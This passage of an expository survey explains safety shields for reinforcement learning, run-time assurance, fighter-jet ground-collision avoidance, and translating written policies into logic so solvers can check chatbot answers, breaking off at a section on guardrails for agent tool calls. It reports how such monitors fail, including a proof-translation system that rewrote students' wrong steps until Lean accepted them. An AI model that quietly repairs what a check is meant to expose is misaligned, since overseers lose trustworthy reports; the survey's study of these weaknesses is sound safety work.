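Suppose a vehicle is at distance d from a wall. At each step its controller picks a new speed, at most one unit above or below the old one, and the vehicle moves forward a distance equal to the new speed. It may stop at the wall but must not go past it. If it picks speed v and then brakes as hard as it can, it covers v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 before it stops. Picking speed v is therefore safe exactly when d is at least v(v + 1)/2.

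At distance 10 and speed 4, the vehicle may stay at 4, which needs 10, but may not rise to 5, which needs 15. If a learned controller asks to accelerate at every step, and the shield substitutes the fastest safe speed, this happens:

| Distance | Current speed | Requested | Safe choices | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
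| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most problems have no such simple formula, so a computer finds the safe states by working backwards, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains. It starts a list with the forbidden states, here everything beyond the wall. It then adds every state from which all actions lead to a state on the list, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The first round adds distance 0 at speed 2, because the vehicle can only slow to 1 and must crash. The second adds distance 2 at speed 3, and the third adds distance 5 at speed 4. A vehicle in that last state is still three steps from crashing, but no controller could prevent the crash. The states not on the final list form the safe set.

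The computer treats the surroundings as an opponent that can also make moves. Suppose the brakes may fail once, at any step, leaving the speed unchanged. A state now goes on the list if, whatever the vehicle does, the opponent can respond in a way that leads to a crash. At distance 10 and speed 4, the vehicle now has to brake immediately. If it stayed at speed 4, it would move to distance 6, where the brakes could fail. It would then reach distance 2 still at speed 4, and even slowing to speed 3 would take it past the wall.

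### From a written rule to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Some of the same researchers had proposed shields for ordinary reactive software two years earlier. The 2017 method needs a rule and a simplified model of the surroundings.

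The rule is in temporal logic, a logic for statements about order in time. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres, where the program opens and closes an inlet valve once a second. In words, the rule reads:

```
always: level > 0  and  level < 100
always: if the valve is open now and closed next,
        it stays closed for two more steps
always: if the valve is closed now and open next,
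        it stays open for two more steps
```

Software turns this rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks what the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open. The model includes only the flow rates, which are 1 to 2 litres a second in when the valve is open and 0 to 1 litre a second out. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the program has to learn to reduce. Combining the automaton with the model gives a game of 602 states, and the backward computation finds the ones to avoid. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, so opening it at 94 might fill the tank to 100.

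Engineers can put the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the learner also works on a finished network without retraining. During training, though, it can interfere with learning, so Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues say this kind of shield must stay on after training, because the learner may not have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

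### With and without a shield

In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' simulations, a neural network learned to steer a car around a block. With a shield, the network learned faster and the car never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. On the water tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield forced a submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the learner's performance. The shields for the tank, the car and two grid worlds each took two seconds or less to compute.

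An alternative to a shield is to penalise unsafe actions heavily. Alshiekh and colleagues compared the two approaches in a nine-by-nine grid world with bombs, and only the shielded learner reached the highest reward.

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone, which they modelled as trying to hit it. Over five runs, the shielded drone never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded one. The unshielded drone collided during training but eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. In this test, the shield therefore provided most of its measured benefit during training. Afterwards, it mainly added a guarantee that the drone would keep avoiding collisions.

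Zero violations are unsurprising in such tests because the simulator follows the same model used to compute the shield. The results on reward and learning speed are more informative, since the proof does not imply that a shield will help a program learn. A shield can also hinder learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a learner may need to visit unsafe states to understand its task properly.

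Robots move through continuous space, which has infinitely many states to check. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) prove in advance that their shield will have a safe action available in every state. In two simulations, one of a navigation task and one with several agents, the shield kept the learner safe without lowering its success rate.

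### Accepting a small risk

If the brakes in the wall example could fail at every step, no moving vehicle would be safe, and a strict shield would forbid driving. A probabilistic shield instead computes, for each action, the lowest probability of reaching a forbidden state within the next h steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold, ε. The number of steps has to be limited because even a tiny risk becomes nearly certain to cause a failure if it is repeated forever.

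Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a drone flying between buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. They looked 20 steps ahead and tried thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, which had a fairly high risk of hitting a building. With the threshold at 0, it took a long detour and ended with a lower reward. With the shields that allowed some risk, it flew between the buildings but slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the zero-threshold shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

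ε limits the risk the shield accepts at each step, so the risk over a whole mission can be higher. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses four times between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. With ε at 0.1, the shield allows the risky action each time, because the agent could play safe from then on. An agent that takes the risk all four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this because the alternatives they consider either penalize the agent for past risks, even those that turned out well, or tend to end up blocking everything. Le Court et al. (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead offer a strict guarantee on the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state, both during training and afterwards. Their method requires the designers to know the probabilities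 that matter for safety.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

Control engineers have a related design called Simplex, described in the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A complex, unverified controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the system. When a monitor detects an imminent violation, a switch hands control to a simple backup controller. In the wall example, the backup would reduce the speed by one at every step. The Simplex design is unrelated to the simplex algorithm behind Reluplex.

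If engineers have computed the safe set in advance, the monitor only looks up whether the next state is in it. For complicated machines this set may be impossible to compute, so the monitor simulates the backup controller instead. Suppose the vehicle is at distance 10 from the wall and the main controller requests speed 5. In the simulation, the vehicle moves to distance 5, brakes to speed 4 and reaches distance 1, then brakes to speed 3 and hits the wall, so the monitor rejects the request. If the main controller requests speed 4, the simulated vehicle stops just in time, and the monitor allows the action. The simulation has to end in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

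Switching to full braking can be rough on passengers and machinery. A gentler variant, active set invariance filtering, finds the control input u closest to the requested one, u_des, by minimising ‖u − u_des‖² under constraints that keep the system in its safe set. Its corrections are smoother, but it generally needs more computing power.

The original Simplex design also requires a provably safe backup controller, which can be difficult to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes this requirement and proves that the system remains safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup controller only proposes escape plans, which the monitor checks before accepting. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. Even a neural network can propose the plans, because safety depends only on the check.

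Hobbs and colleagues call this family of methods run-time assurance. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens at most about once in a billion flight hours, which is very hard to demonstrate for a learned controller. Run-time assurance helps because most of the proof concerns the monitor and the backup, so engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the network. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, already describes such a design. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

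### Proofs about continuous motion

A car moves continuously while its computer makes decisions at intervals. Logicians call this combination a hybrid system. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and decides every half second. If it accelerates now, it covers 10.25 metres before its next decision and reaches 21 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 44.1 metres. It may therefore accelerate only if the nearest obstacle ahead is at least 54.35 metres away.

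If variables replace these numbers, a theorem prover can prove the rule for every speed, distance and braking power at once. The proof doesn't list states, so it works no matter how many there are. A learned controller can then take any action that obeys the rule.

*Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) lists several such combinations. One combines such proofs with reinforcement learning, and another with a neural network that steers a vehicle along a series of waypoints. A third adds verification of the network itself, which could supply the guarantee about actual flight paths that the ACAS Xu proofs lacked. Several use ideas from ModelPlex, a technique that turns a proved model into a run-time check that the real system is behaving as the model predicts. Platzer concedes that people still have to formalise each application by hand and help with difficult proofs.

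### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The best-documented system of this type in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre.

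In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the counts date from different times. Both organisations helped develop the system, but when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive, there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Before deployment, the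 system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Technicians were still servicing it in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, not a learned system. Its record is good evidence that a simple automatic backup can work outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that one would work with a neural network. Pilots seldom fly towards the ground until the last moment, whereas a network trained for speed might constantly operate at the edge of the safe set, where any error in the model matters most. Könighofer and colleagues describe the use of shielded learning in robotics and driving as "first steps".

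### Wrong models and wrong inputs

A shield's guarantee applies to its model, which may differ from the real system. If the road in the wall example is wet and the model assumes dry brakes, the shield can approve every action that leads to the crash. Designers can allow for wet brakes only if they have thought of them. Könighofer and colleagues similarly note that a shield does not prevent the agent from reaching a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless.

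The shield also needs accurate information about the system's state. In the Seaquest experiment, the network received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers on board directly from the simulator. Real vehicles have no such source, so if a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the shield won't stop the car from driving into them. Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because terrain is fixed and its designers could store it on a map. It still does not start a recovery if it detects a failure in a subsystem it relies on, because with bad navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

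*Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a shield that is rebuilt as a robot moves through a crowd. The shield predicts where pedestrians will go and uses statistics to measure how uncertain those predictions are. It can meet any probability threshold the designer chooses, but because the guarantee is statistical, some chance of a collision remains.

More detailed models soon become too large. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. A model of one car on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with 50 speeds and 36 headings, has 1.8 billion states. Adding a second car brings the total to about 3 × 10^18. Leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the car's destination, makes the model much smaller, but it must still include the other cars.

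### Shields that interfere too much

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in order as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, which would leave them with no protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a recovery.

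The owner of a learned controller can get annoyed with its shield and switch it off, so it would help if people could see why the shield had blocked an action. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that automatically computed shields are often as hard to interpret as the networks they guard, and they use decision trees to make the shields readable.

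Shields can also interfere with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If separate backups handle the two dangers, the one that avoids the ground may carry the aircraft across the boundary. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

A shield that prevents every collision may still keep a vehicle from completing its task, for example by never letting it move. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and stay within its budget.

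## Turning written rules into logic and checking a model's answers against it

MYCIN applied rules to reach an answer, and a doctor decided whether to trust it. A language model can instead produce the answer, and a rule base can check it. This avoids much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because the rules a company wants its chatbot to follow are often already written down in refund policies, terms of service or statutes. But that text still has to be translated into logic, and errors in the translation can make the check wrong.

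### From a policy to a verdict

Suppose a shop's policy is "Refunds over 50 dollars need approval", and its chatbot promises a customer an 80-dollar refund without approval. Before the chatbot goes into service, a language model translates the policy into a rule over named variables. Each time the chatbot answers a customer, a language model also translates the answer into facts:

```
rule:    amount > 50  implies  approved
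facts:   amount = 80,  approved = false
```

A solver then checks whether the rule and the facts can all be true at once. They can't, because 80 is more than 50, so the rule requires approval. The program sends the chatbot the contradiction and the rule that caused it, and the chatbot revises its answer to say that a manager must approve the refund first.

Now suppose the translator wrote the implication the wrong way round. In SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers that puts the operator first, the two versions contain exactly the same symbols:

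```
correct:    (=> (> amount 50) approved)
reversed:   (=> approved (> amount 50))
```

The solver accepts both, but they disagree about two of the four possible kinds of refund:

| Refund | Approved? | Correct rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | yes | passes | passes |
| $80 | no | fails | passes |
| $30 | yes | passes | fails |
| $30 | no | passes | passes |

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so an unapproved refund of any size satisfies the reversed rule. The reversed rule also blocks a harmless 30-dollar refund that a manager approved.

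How much harm this does depends on how the shop uses the result. If the shop blocks only answers that contradict the rules, the 80-dollar promise gets through. Releasing only answers that the rules prove would stop it, because the reversed rule doesn't prove whether an 80-dollar refund has approval. This stricter policy is much safer when rules are missing or garbled, but it also holds back every correct answer that the rules don't prove.

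### Valid form and correct meaning

A translation is syntactically correct if it follows the grammar of the formal language, which a parser can check quickly. It is semantically correct if it is true in exactly the situations the original sentence allows.

To test whether two formulas A and B mean the same thing, a solver looks for a situation where A holds and B fails, then for one where B holds and A fails. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the two refund rules, the solver finds both: the approved 30-dollar refund and the unapproved 80-dollar one. This test is exact, but it needs a reference translation already known to be right, which benchmarks include but a shop that needs the translator doesn't have.

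Trying a few examples is a much weaker test. If the shop tried only an approved refund of 80 dollars and an unapproved one of 30, both rules would give the same results. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies translations that run without error and produce the expected verdict but mean something different from the original. Its main benchmark contains 950 translations by real language models, and 260 of them had this fault. Checking only the solver's verdict cannot detect any of these, because a correct translation would produce the same verdict.

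*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes a checklist of typical errors that can occur even when the syntax is valid. Besides reversed implications, it covers swapped arguments (who did what to whom), negations applied to the wrong part of the sentence, confusion between "all" and "some", wrong numbers, and statements of what may happen turned into statements of what does happen.

### How accurate the translations are

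*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 short descriptions of planning tasks, each with a correct version in PDDL. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The language model receives a description and a file that defines the possible actions, and must write a second file with the objects, the starting state and the goal.

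Comparing such files is awkward because people can write the same goal in many ways. With only two blocks, for example, "b1 is on b2" already implies that b2 is on the table, so a file that lists both facts has the same goal as one that lists only the first. Zuo and colleagues therefore add every implied fact to both goals, represent each problem as a graph, and look for a one-to-one matching of the objects that makes the graphs identical.

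GPT-4o wrote files that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases, and a planner could find a plan for 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best model that Zuo and colleagues trained for the task, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, reached 34.2%. Some of the failures occurred because the models often declared types for objects in domains that have none, rather than because they misunderstood the task. They probably did this because they had seen typed versions of the same puzzles in training. Accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations.

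People still quote these numbers, but the models are old. A 2026 survey, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents and supports this with the range of 24.8% to 34.2%. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium tasks, and allowed each up to two rounds of repair. They also tried harder problems that involve time or numerical quantities such as fuel:

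| Model | Planetarium, same meaning | The same, with one worked example in the prompt | Time and number problems, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 22–25% |

GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as GPT-4o had, so the sample probably wasn't easier than the original test. The translation problem is close to solved for short puzzle descriptions.

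The last column looks much worse, but it uses a stricter measure. Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence test for these problems, so they counted only files that matched the reference exactly, apart from object names. A file that fails this test may still describe the right task. Some mismatches were real errors, such as a missing instruction about what to minimise, but the true accuracy could be anywhere between the exact-match figure and nearly 100%. Rosa and colleagues also point out that their descriptions already resemble PDDL in structure, unlike most descriptions that customers or legislators write.

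A result from mathematics is similarly encouraging. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's translations of single-answer problems into the language of the proof assistant Lean. If automated provers can prove the formal statement with two different answers filled in, the translation must be wrong. This test found errors in 1.8% of the translations. The real error rate is probably higher, because the test misses mistranslations that still allow only one answer.

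### Statutes, and answers that are wrong

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard benchmark for translating English into temporal logic with 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws. The benchmark sentences average 9 words, and the laws average 273. Four language-model translators, working independently, produced formulas that all had the same meaning for 86.7% of the benchmark sentences but only 25.0% of the laws. Agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right, but when the four formulas don't all have the same meaning, at least one must be wrong.

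Their own method uses such disagreements as evidence. It converts each formula into an automaton and computes concrete sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. A language model then judges each sequence against the text of the law, and the translators revise their formulas. Afterwards, the translations of 89 of the 106 reviewed laws (84%) met a condition that any correct translation must meet. Incorrect translations can meet it too, so 84% is an upper limit on the share of these laws translated correctly.

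Saha and colleagues also found serious flaws in the existing benchmarks. In one of them, 76% of the test items appeared word for word in the training data. Others contained sentences with two reasonable readings, such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there". It is unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 on its way to AP1, but the benchmark accepts only one reading.

A safety check also has to translate wrong answers as faithfully as right ones. Wrong answers seem to be harder to translate, and overall accuracy figures hide this. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times as high. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't fit, and Lean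 rejected the resulting statement. The system then revised the statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the mistake that the check should have exposed, even though the system had been prompted to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

Many translation systems have a repair loop of this kind. It increases the share of translations that are well-formed, but it could easily turn a chatbot's false claim into a true one before the solver checks it.

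### Catching a wrong translation

One remedy is to translate several times and keep the most common result. Singh and colleagues measured how well this and other methods separate faithful translations from deceptive ones. Their score is the probability that a method rates a random faithful translation above a random deceptive one, so guessing gives 0.5. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863. This is useful, but it fails when the translations share a mistake, as may well happen when similar models translate the same awkward sentence.

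In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a round trip to check translations of rules into logic. They translate a rule into logic, translate the logic back into English, translate that English into logic again, and use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. If the formulas are not equivalent, a language model tries to identify which of the three steps went wrong, and the system repeats the process only from that step. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas's transport and wildlife codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A separate language model estimated that rules that failed the check had changed meaning in translation 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed.

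Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong translation can pass. For example, the reversed refund rule translates back to "Approved refunds must be over 50 dollars", which a competent translator turns into the same reversed rule. The error occurs in the first step, and the later steps preserve it. When Singh and colleagues tested back-translation on their deceptive cases, it scored only 0.578, barely better than guessing.

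Singh and colleagues got their best result, 0.961, from a language model trained to judge whether a formula matches a text. A solver produced the training labels by comparing translations with references, but the trained model doesn't need a reference. Some test problems had also appeared in training, but the score was still 0.955 without them. An untrained judge can be much worse. In Rosa and colleagues' study, the model that criticised the translations agreed with a manual review in only 13 of 24 cases, little better than chance. In both cases, the guarantee depends on a learned system's judgement, which the logic was supposed to replace.

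Acar and Goldweber (2026) argue in *Safe Autoformalization* that a rule meant for enforcement doesn't have to match the intention exactly. It only has to be sufficient, meaning that everything it allows is acceptable. A sufficient rule may be too strict and cause inconvenience, but it won't allow violations.

One of their examples is the requirement that all requests to a payment service be authenticated. A language model proposes several formulas, and a solver orders them by strictness. Requiring both a mutual exchange of certificates and a signed token is stricter than requiring certificates alone, which is stricter than accepting any valid credentials. The search starts from a strict formula and moves to a weaker one only if a language model judges that the additional cases this would allow still satisfy the requirement. The only dangerous error is wrongly accepting a weaker formula, since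 wrongly rejecting one just leaves the rule stricter than necessary.

Experts judged 20 cases from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and this method never chose an unsafe formula in them. A majority vote among translations did so in 5. When Acar and Goldweber asked the same model about each formula as a whole, without the ordering, it also chose an unsafe formula in 5 cases, and it rejected every formula in 6 others. Twenty cases is a small sample, and they found at least 3 unsafe choices in a further 152 statements. Still, breaking one large judgement into small ones that can mostly fail safely seems better than voting.

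Their method can also identify what to ask the user. Suppose a policy reads "Staff may refund up to 50 dollars without approval". One translation requires approval above 50 dollars, and another requires it at 50 dollars and above. The solver can find the one case where they differ, an unapproved refund of exactly 50 dollars. The program can ask the shop about that case and enforce the stricter version until somebody answers.

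### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS made a commercial version of the whole process generally available in August 2025 as Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a research paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, who built it, describes how it works. A language model divides a policy document into passages and translates each into rules, and the program then merges variables that mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. Customers can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them on examples.

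When a chatbot gives an answer, three language models each translate it into premises (the customer's circumstances) and a conclusion. If the translations don't agree in logic, the program reports that the answer is ambiguous. Otherwise a solver returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the solver found |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the conclusion |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply the opposite |
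| Satisfiable | They imply neither |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |

An and colleagues illustrate this with the entrance fee to a park. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, when admission costs $37.50, and a chatbot wrongly replies that the money isn't enough. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit would cost $35.75. But visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each that are worth a dollar towards admission. Using them limits the discount to 25%, which brings the price to $38.125 with the processing fee but before tax, and 15 credits cost $9 and cover $15 of that. The senior pays $9 plus the remaining $23.125, which comes to $35.34 with tax, so the senior can afford the visit.

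Solvers are good at combining several interacting rules, and this one returned "satisfiable" with both scenarios, one with credits and one without. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, two of Anthropic's models at the time, had judged the chatbot's answer correct even when they reasoned at length.

The overall results are less impressive. An and colleagues took 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, some correct and some that they had altered to be wrong, and ran each three times. Nobody had corrected the rules by hand. They compared their system with, among others, a language model as judge, SelfCheckGPT (which looks for inconsistencies between repeated answers) and LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic. Their main measure, which they call soundness, is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals. The last row follows from that definition:

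| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| The same, with one translation instead of three | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Language model as judge, three votes that all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Rejecting every answer | 0 | 0 | 100% |

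This measure is much weaker than soundness in logic, and a program can score highly by approving very little. Automated Reasoning checks approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and about one in eighteen of its approvals was wrong. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, whereas rejecting everything would have scored 33%. An and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but argue that a wrongful approval costs a bank or an airline more than a referral to a human.

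That is a reasonable defence of caution, but the table doesn't show that logic is needed to achieve it. With a single translation, the system made about the same trade-off as a language model that read the document and voted three times. Repeated translation reduced wrongful approvals from 27 to 10, but also removed nearly half the correct approvals. We can't tell from these figures whether a similarly strict panel of language models would have done as well.

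AWS's advertising uses different terms, promising "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and "provable assurance" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). AWS repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement explains how AWS measured it. The only figure near 99% in the researchers' main experiment is for their version of soundness, and a customer who mistook that for accuracy would expect a very different product. The mathematical guarantee covers what the solver deduces from the rules and facts it receives, but not the translation that produced them.

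The company is more careful elsewhere. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only report their findings, so the customer's own software has to do any blocking of answers.

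### What review and revision add

Human review of the rules helps a good deal. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy into logic and tested the result on 62 statements and answers. Without review, the system approved 11 of the 44 correct ones and 2 of the 18 wrong ones. After several hours of work on the rules, it approved 20 correct ones and no wrong ones. Only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers, so the results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, and 18 wrong answers are too few to establish a low error rate.

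Much of that work was deciding what the policy meant. The airline offers a refund if a flight is at least five hours late, but the policy leaves open whether a passenger who waited and flew anyway can claim one. It also doesn't cover a death on the day of travel rather than before it. No translator can get such rules right, because the text doesn't settle these cases.

The solver's feedback also helps chatbots revise their answers. On reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the system judged valid from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, where the two scenarios show which condition is missing. Since the same system judged the result, some revisions may only have made an answer easier to translate. Stronger evidence comes from 14 questions in the earlier benchmark that people had marked as unanswerable from the documents.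 After up to ten rounds of revision, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to only one of them. The panel of language-model judges approved answers to nine, and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is tolerable for a refund enquiry but slow for a conversation.

### Exceptions and logic programs

The most instructive error in the Ryanair rules came from a mishandled exception. The policy states near its beginning that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later, it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translator turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so one rule required a refund for a passenger refused boarding and the other forbade it. When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger that she could get a refund, the verdict was "impossible".

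Human readers know that a specific exception overrides a general rule, but standard logic has no such convention. The translator must write every exception into the general rule's condition, and somebody must edit that condition whenever the policy gains another exception. Logic programs handle this more naturally. In answer set programming, a relative of Prolog whose solvers look for sets of conclusions that are consistent with all the rules, the policy could read:

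```
no_refund :- operated, not travelled, not exempt.
exempt    :- denied_boarding.
refund    :- denied_boarding.
```

Here "not" means "cannot be derived". If the passenger was refused boarding, the solver derives "exempt", the first rule no longer applies, and the contradiction disappears. Adding an exception takes only one new line. An and colleagues mention Catala, a programming language whose notation is designed for statutes and has the same pattern of rules and exceptions built in.

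The drawback is that if a customer doesn't mention that the airline refused to board her, the program concludes that she gets no refund, whereas Amazon's solver would treat the missing fact as unknown and return both possibilities. Which approach is better depends on whether the facts can be assumed complete, which is usually true of a company's own database but not of a chat.

Researchers have often connected language models to Prolog and answer set programming, but mostly to find answers rather than check them. The language model translates the problem into logic and the solver finds the answer, so there is no independent answer to check. According to Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, one such experiment raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 57.1% to 80.4%, but GPT-4's only from 92.0% to 95.2%. The solver has less to correct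 when the model is better. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) come closer to checking in *VeriCoT*, which translates each step of a language model's written reasoning into logic and tests whether it follows from stated premises. This can expose a correct answer that rests on a bad argument.

### Cyc as a checker

A company's policy covers very little of what a chatbot might say. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus, proposes using Cyc, Lenat's huge store of common-sense rules. Cyc would reject a language model's false statements, supply true ones for its training, and provide a chain of reasons for its conclusions. The language model would also suggest new rules for Cyc, so people might no longer have to write them all by hand.

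Lenat died in August 2023, about a month after the paper appeared. Nobody seems to have published a measured trial of Cyc as a checker for language models since then. Translation would be much harder than for the refund policy, which has only a few dozen variables, because the translator would have to pick the right concept from Cyc's enormous vocabulary for every word of an open-ended conversation. The solver would also often be unable to prove either a statement or its opposite, because even Cyc leaves out most of what people talk about.

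### Medicine and law

AWS lists healthcare and legal services among the industries that its product suits, but there are very few measured trials in either field. The studies of Texas and Virginia statutes tested whether a translation preserved the meaning of the law, but did not check legal advice against the translation. An and colleagues report no separate results for medical or legal answers. *LeanGuard* (2026) mentions a system from the same year that checks clinical reports against formalised findings and clinical knowledge, but gives no results for it. There appears to be no published study in which such a check changed what doctors or lawyers did, or what happened to their patients or clients.

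Law is probably easier to handle this way than medicine, because a statute is the standard an answer must meet, even if courts have to settle its ambiguities. A medical guideline only approximates what is good for a patient. MYCIN's builders found that judging a prescription takes medical knowledge beyond the written rules, and translating guidelines automatically would not supply that knowledge. Rules that only exclude a drug, as one of MYCIN's did, are a more promising place to start.

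## Rules that block an agent's unsafe actions

An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as look up a booking or cancel a ticket. Tool calls are in one respect easier to check than a chatbot's answers, because each has a formal structure, with a name and a list of arguments, that a program can compare with a rule without first translating it from English. A symbolic guardrail is a rule that ordinary code or a solver enforces in this way, without relying on a model's judgement. Somebody still has to turn the policy into rules, and the policy's meaning can be lost when they do.

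### The path of one tool call

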